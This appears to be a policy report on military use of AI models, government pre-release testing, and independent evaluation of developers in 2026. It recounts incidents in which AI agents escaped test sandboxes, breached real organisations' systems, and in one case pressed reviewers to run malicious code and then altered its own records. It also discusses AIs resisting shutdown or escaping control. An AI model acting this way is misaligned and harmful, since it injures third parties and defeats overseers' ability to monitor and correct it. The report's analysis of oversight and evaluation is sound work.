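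### Shared ground and a better survey

Practitioners and safety researchers agree most clearly about testing. About three quarters of IST's respondents rated model testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, a higher share than for any other measure. Many wrote that the government cannot test AI systems itself and has to trust the companies that sell them. Outside experts also doubt public institutions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

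International coordination had the lowest rating, with 44% considering it effective, although 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons. Researchers who offer the Pentagon a better test for dangerous behaviour will probably find people there who want it. Some officials may accept that the danger is real but doubt that an agreement on MIRI's proposed halt would hold.

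The remaining difference is about what to do first. If they could fund only one new team, many practitioners would presumably have it look for foreign hackers and makers of biological weapons, whereas MIRI would want it to find and stop dangerous training runs. Some work serves both aims. For example, protecting a model's files from theft keeps them from an enemy and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

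A better survey would ask both communities the same questions in the same month. It would draw officers and civilian officials at random from staff lists in several allied countries, and safety researchers from institutes and company safety teams. About 400 people in each group would give a margin of error of five percentage points. Respondents would estimate the chance of three specific events, instead of answering questions about "control" in general. The events would be an AI resisting shutdown for a day, an AI spreading and surviving for a month, and an AI that nobody can ever stop. Respondents would then divide a fixed budget between preventing misuse, accidents and loss of control.

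The Forecasting Research Institute could run such a survey, since it has worked with both practitioners and AI experts. It should also repeat the survey to see whether new incidents change people's minds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a precedent, a survey of AI researchers that has run four times since 2016. If the two groups gave similar odds but divided the budget differently, they would disagree about priorities, and a minister could settle that by funding both priorities. If officers gave a permanent escape one chance in a thousand and safety researchers gave it one in five, no budget would satisfy both groups, and they would first need to jointly examine the evidence from the models.

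## Who decides how the military may use a company's models

Small majorities of the practitioners IST surveyed would rule out AI that kills without human authorisation and the use of AI in mass surveillance. Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to nearly the same two limits in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for any lawful purpose. When the company refused, the government declared it a risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed on whether that declaration was legal.

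### How a developer's limits reach a military user

A developer can limit what a military customer does with its model through a usage policy, training, or monitoring software, or by running the model on computers it controls. The details in the last column come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of how these limits worked for Claude.

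| Limit | How it works | Claude on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The customer agrees by contract not to do certain things | Banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this |
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline some requests | Stay with the model wherever it runs |
| Monitoring | Software checks requests and may block them | Recorded a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic could not see, and blocked nothing |
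| Hosting | Whoever runs the computers can see how people use the model and can switch it off | Anthropic could not read prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery |

The Pentagon got Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies accepted Anthropic's usage policy. If an analyst on a classified network asked Claude to compile files on 10,000 Americans, the policy would forbid it, but Anthropic would never learn of the request. Claude might refuse if its training covered such a case and it could tell that the people were Americans. Otherwise, the only protection would be the Pentagon's own lawyers and inspectors.

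Trained refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. To add or remove a refusal in a model that the Pentagon already has, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

### From Project Maven to the agreements of 2025

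In an earlier dispute, in 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, including Palantir. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

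In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

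### The Anthropic dispute

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

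From December to early March, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

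Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the department needed Claude, which conflicts with treating it as too dangerous to use.

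Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

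The formal designation came days later and relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations and had questioned Claude's use in one operation.

Michael later explained both complaints. The one about an approval role came from a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. No commander could have accepted that condition if they meant it seriously. The other complaint was about an Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

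The government did not consistently behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had invoked two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, with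 Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate an information technology product |
| Danger from Claude | No greater than from any other "black box" model | Claude might not perform as the Pentagon needed |
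| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | No, the Pentagon acted before hearing the company | Yes, it gave prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The wording of the laws partly explains the difference, since "any person" covers an American company much more easily than "an adversary" does. It is less clear that a supplier manipulates a product by openly stating what it won't do. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words point to other threats.

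The two courts also focused on different technical risks. In California, Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. He dropped that claim a week later, and the government instead argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Katsas gave more weight to training. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

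The government's case is stronger on training, because trained refusals stay with the model wherever it is used. But the argument could apply to any supplier, since all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed from the others in arguing publicly over a contract, and a company planning sabotage would be very unlikely to announce its objections beforehand.

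The Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and can bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). But Lin's ruling rejected both Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic unrelated to defence work and eight civilian agencies' orders to stop using its products. An aircraft maker can therefore use Claude to design an airliner but not to carry out a Pentagon contract.

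On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

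### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the breakdown. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause it published applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The policy in force at the time called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves room for considerable autonomy. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, which would matter if Hegseth's new directive on autonomous weapons loosened them. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

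OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater". That may be unfair, because a developer that controls the safety software has more practical power to stop misuse than Anthropic had. But OpenAI would need grounds in the contract to block a request that the Pentagon's lawyers considered legal.

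xAI also accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work in February. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April, with wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but no right to veto lawful operations.

In September the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract records, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The records, many of them heavily redacted, cover the agreements of July 2025 and later amendments. The Intercept's article describes a much closer relationship than an ordinary sale of software. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon and to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for uses from logistics to warfighting. A developer working this closely with the Pentagon can influence how the armed forces use AI without prohibiting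 any use in its usage policy.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of an expanded agreement included a Pentagon request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement within hours. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. So it is unclear what OpenAI signed, but even by the company's account, the Pentagon made the request.

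Asking for a low refusal rate can be reasonable, depending on which requests the model stops refusing. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests a month, of which 10 are illegal. The model refuses 8 of those 10, but also wrongly refuses 100 of the other 9,990. A contract that demanded the fewest possible refusals would encourage the developer to remove the 8 correct refusals along with the 100 wrongful ones. A better contract would limit wrongful refusals and separately measure how often the model refused illegal requests.

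### Why an elected government should decide

After the government's win in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, stated its position that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted by CGTN (2026)). Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. People who like Anthropic's two limits might also object to another company's. A company that refuses to help monitor Americans might later refuse to help defend Taiwan because it has customers in China.

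Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. Katsas noted that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it could rely on the model. Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a supplier's reliability. The problem would get worse with more suppliers, because a system built from three companies' models might have to comply with all three companies' prohibitions.

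This argument depends heavily on the word "lawful". The government's own lawyers usually decide what that means for a secret programme, and a court may never review their answer. The law can also fall behind what machines can do. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A few analysts can use such data to follow only a few people, but AI could use it to follow millions. Allowing every lawful use would then give the government a new power over its citizens that no legislature had voted for.

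### Why a developer may refuse

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in May that a government that finds a model unsuitable can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth had made a similar point when he told Amodei that he had many other vendors. A supplier doesn't control military operations by declining a sale that its competitors are eager to make.

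A developer may also know about failures that its customer hasn't seen. The maker of a transport aircraft sets a maximum load without gaining authority over how the air force uses the aircraft. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about this kind of technical limit. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model on prompts that resemble real tasks, but no set of prompts can cover everything an enemy might do to deceive the model.

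The argument from reliability justifies a ban only while the model remains unreliable, so a developer that uses this argument ought to show its test results and say what would change its mind. The argument also works poorly for surveillance, because a more reliable Claude might collect less by mistake but would be a better tool for watching people. Anthropic's objection there is mainly moral and rests on a company's freedom to choose its work.

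That freedom means little if using it can ruin a company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. A company worth over a trillion dollars could survive such losses, but a start-up probably couldn't. The government also has other ways to apply pressure, such as the export controls it used on Anthropic's models in June.

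If every capable developer refused, however, a handful of executives would be setting military policy. That didn't happen in 2026, because the other three developers accepted the Pentagon's standard. On the public record, the Pentagon had a fair reason to buy from another company. Its case for treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur was much weaker, although two of the three appeals judges accepted it. Military opinion was divided. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did IST, jointly with former defence secretary Leon Panetta.

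### What Congress could settle

A refusal by one company often moves the work to another, as Google's did in 2018. An act of Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would also take effect quickly, because a contract that allows "any lawful use" would no longer cover a use that Congress had made illegal.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act*, a bill introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. It covers both of Anthropic's limits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs have also introduced bills on military AI. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

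A Senate committee's text of July 2026 addresses the use of AI in nuclear launch, which IST's survey showed is the easiest use to agree to limit. Writing that limit into law would stop a later administration from quietly changing the existing policy, but it would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, which was about other uses.

The harder limits need careful definitions. The US Navy's Phalanx guns can already detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. A ban on weapons that fire without a human decision would have to exempt such defences, or ships would lose this automatic protection. A ban on mass surveillance would have to specify how many people count as "mass" and whether it covers data the government has bought.

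Congress would also need a way to check compliance on classified networks. The military version of Claude already assigns risk scores to prompts, and Anthropic cannot access the records. Congress could require similar records for every model and have the Pentagon's inspector general review them. The inspector general could then report violations to the armed services committees without revealing classified information to the company.

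### What a better contract could settle

Andrew Bowne, a lawyer and officer in the US armed forces, studied what attracts AI companies to defence work before this dispute began. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at such companies and interviewed some of them. He found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred agreements that both sides could negotiate quickly and revise as the work went on over agreements that fixed every requirement at the start.

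He recommends greater use of "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most federal procurement rules. He also wants the Pentagon to develop an ethical framework for AI together with companies, universities and foreign partners. This would give developers a say in the rules before a particular sale depended on them.

Flexible contracting is not enough by itself. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was already an "other transaction", a flexible type of contract, and the Pentagon still asked the company to keep its models' refusals to a minimum. Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated for three months, by all accounts politely, without reaching an agreement.

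Collaboration could have helped more with autonomous weapons. A contract might let Claude identify incoming drones while a person made every decision to fire. The two sides would agree in advance on an acceptable error rate and an independent body to measure it. If Claude met that standard over, say, 10,000 trials that included attempts to deceive it, they would have to reconsider the ban on autonomous weapons. If they still disagreed, either could end the contract without penalty after a six-month handover. Commanders would know the rules before an operation began and would not need to call the company during it.

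Tests like these could not settle the argument about surveillance, because Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on what Claude can do and still disagree about whether the government should watch its citizens that way.

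## What governments learn about unreleased models and incidents

Commanders learn little about a developer's stronger, unreleased models by testing one that the armed forces have already bought. The unreleased models matter most to a halt, a threat of sabotage or a race. Since the summer of 2026, the US government has had an arrangement for seeing some of them early, under rules it keeps secret. Most public information about how the newest models misbehave comes from the developers, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models.

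### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. President Trump signed it on 2 June, in the same month as his memorandum on military AI, and gave officials 60 days to set up this process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, works with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security on classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations.
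2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
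5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The last three steps are voluntary, and the order explicitly gives the government no power to require a licence before a company develops or releases a model. The window is at most 30 days, so a developer could offer a week. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq. The window also ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before it goes on general sale.

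The Commerce Department already had a civilian programme for testing models before release, run through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to join. The order left that programme in place but gave the head of an intelligence agency the power to decide which models count.

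The order's threshold is based on hacking ability, which is the wrong measure for anyone worried about superintelligence, because a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at AI research could fall below it. The order also ties government access to a model's release. In July 2026 Anthropic had a model, used only inside the company, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which Anthropic also doesn't offer to the general public. A developer could use a model like that for months to design its successor without reaching the point at which it would show the NSA anything.

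### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version on general sale. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. Customers regained access to both on 1 July.

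The NSA's tests played no part in this. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials were apparently alarmed by a report from Amazon that someone could get round the model's safeguards. The article criticised the government for having no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Officials also acted after the release, when customers already depended on the model.

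The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a model's future answers don't exist yet, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department has said that potential access to something is not a release of it. The department could have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for them. The controls lasted only 19 days, so no court had time to settle the question.

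OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned to release the model to everyone. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

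### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for Lawfare. He argues at more length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licence, but a company that has watched the government take a competitor's products off the market isn't free to refuse a request. The government then decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing authority does.

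People who usually disagree with his think tank reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime as early as 26 June. The James Madison Institute warned that a government able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

The main argument against Conner is legal. According to Just Security, Trump could not have created a mandatory scheme without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked one. That is true of a formal scheme, but a court can only stop a measure that somebody challenges. OpenAI complied with an informal request and had its approval within two weeks, so it had little reason to sue. Two cases in one month show that the government can delay a release when it wants to and that developers know this, but they don't prove that every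 later model has needed permission.

Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He objects to the lack of published rules, because without them a president could hold back one company's model and approve a friend's. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had not hired the experts it needed, and that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve (quoted by PYMNTS).

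The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details, and Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, went to court to enforce a request for information (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2 September 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to publish the framework, according to The Information. Conner lists what outsiders can't tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The restriction on sharing matters particularly to Britain, because AISI can't test an American model if the developer isn't allowed to send it.

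The order makes clear who acts, but it does badly on the other tests of an actionable option. It gives no power over a company that declines, its trigger is classified, and nobody outside government can check whether it has worked.

### The incidents of July and August

While officials were finishing the framework, frontier models attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be safe.

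OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They reached live systems at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). METR later investigated how the models had behaved and worked together.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The intrusions went back to April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached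 Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported this on 9 September and said that the company had notified everyone affected. Preparing for METR's review therefore brought to light a case that had gone unnoticed for about seven months, before METR had read any of the files.

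AISI's incident was different because AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. It tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions" (AISI's *Incident Report*, 4 August) to find out the worst they can do. Between 25 and 28 July it set several models a hacking challenge, with some of their safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Cyber Daily. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to get human reviewers to run malicious code and, when they questioned it, altered its earlier records (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*). AISI said that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

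AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing, though the behaviour had started up to three days earlier. It cut off the models' access the same day and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. A week later it published a 35-page technical report that described its own mistakes, including not explicitly telling the agents what they must not do online. This doesn't quite match OpenAI's account, which said the test prompt had prohibited what its model did.

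The developers probably did not stage their incidents to promote their products, though some commentators suspected it. Staging was unlikely for a company about to sell shares, and AISI, which has no products to promote, later found similar behaviour in its own tests.

It is harder to settle what the incidents reveal about alignment. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later retreated from that letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but it explains why Claude then broke into a real company's systems only in so far as Claude believed the company was part of the exercise. AISI's test deliberately used the real internet,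 and Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 attempts. Anthropic returned to those transcripts in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside an independent report.

The US government's response was mostly private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 5 August 2026) reported that officials and developers were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued that voluntary reports had not been enough and that companies should have to report incidents to a government able to investigate them. The January case partly supports him. A duty to report would not have helped while Anthropic didn't know about the incident, but a power to investigate might have.

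### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audit. Their pledges include working with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two weeks later. The Accord is only a pledge, so a company that chose a friendly auditor or ignored a critical one would risk little beyond its reputation.

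The Super Intelligence Force has more authority because the Director of National Intelligence leads it and the vice president is a member. Trump announced it in early October for a term of 120 days. That term ends around the beginning of February 2027, close to when the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI must report to Congress.

One of the force's tasks, assigned to the Pentagon's Emil Michael, is to create a protocol for reporting breaches. It could fill the largest gap exposed over the summer if it tells developers whom to call and how quickly. But if "breach" covers only spies stealing a model, a developer whose own model had broken into another company could stay silent. Michael is also an awkward choice because he wrote the memo that described Anthropic as a possible saboteur, and a company described that way might hesitate to tell him that its model had attacked someone.

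### What METR saw at Anthropic

Independent evaluators had worked with developers for some time before the Accord. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It then examined Anthropic in much more depth.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because other evidence had since shown that the model couldn't do the work.

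The October review was about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read only Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but it redacted nothing.

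METR had much better access for its November assessment. Its staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

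METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index combining many benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

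MAIM's trigger for sabotage would require much the same measurement. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company with its cooperation, and still said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same estimate from outside, while the company tried to stop it.

Readers see even less of the evidence than METR did. Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it could help other developers to go faster. That is a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would be bad for safety, but the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list what it couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

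METR's access exposed one difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing to investors, Anthropic said that it had met its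 threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. An official who relied on the public report in August would have been about three months behind.

### Whether METR is independent enough

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a METR team. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

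Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison with banks is badly wrong. A bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR is also small, and it says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

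Gyges is clearly right about authority, but METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic must have disliked, which counts in favour of its independence. A defence ministry could therefore learn a good deal from METR, but couldn't count on it remaining involved after a serious dispute.

### Three ways of knowing

The NSA, AISI and METR each see a different part of what a developer has built.

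| | Intelligence agency testing in secret (NSA) | Civilian institute testing models (AISI) | Independent evaluator reading internal data (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | A covered model shortly before release, which it can compare with secret intelligence on foreign hackers | How a model behaves when it has fewer safeguards than customers get | Staff, internal records and test results for unreleased models |
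| What the public learns | Neither the results nor the threshold | Detailed findings, including the institute's own errors | Conclusions, often without the main evidence |
| Who can act | The president and the Commerce Department, on uncertain legal grounds | The developer, or ministers who read the findings | The developer, or anyone the published findings persuade |

Secrecy has advantages when the danger is hacking. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train their models to do well on them and criminals would learn which models to steal. The NSA can also compare a model's abilities with those of foreign hackers, which civilian testers usually can't. But people who can't see the results, including those in other governments, can't learn from them or use them to correct mistakes. A ministry in Ottawa or Canberra learned more from AISI's 35 pages than from everything the NSA has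 done under the June order.

Any agency testing a finished model needs a great many trials to find rare behaviour. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its attempts at AISI's challenge. With only five independent runs, AISI would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs. A month may be enough for that many runs if somebody has thought of the right test. METR's method depends less on guessing the right test, because its staff can look at what the models have already done in ordinary use, but it takes months and requires the company's cooperation.

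Suppose that in the spring of 2027 a developer's unreleased model began to do nearly all of the company's research. The NSA would have no right to see it under the June order, because the company would not be planning a release. AISI could test it only if the company sent it to London. METR might well notice if it still had access, and could publish its conclusion, but the company could cut most of the supporting evidence. The president could then order the company to stop, but would have to defend that order in court with the evidence that remained.

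## New forms of cooperation between defence bodies, safety researchers and developers

If an AI developer's unreleased model began doing most of the company's research in 2027, the people who had to respond would hardly know one another. Six forms of cooperation could bring them together before then. The easiest needs only a room for an afternoon, while the hardest requires the US and Chinese governments to believe each other.

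### Practising an AGI crisis together

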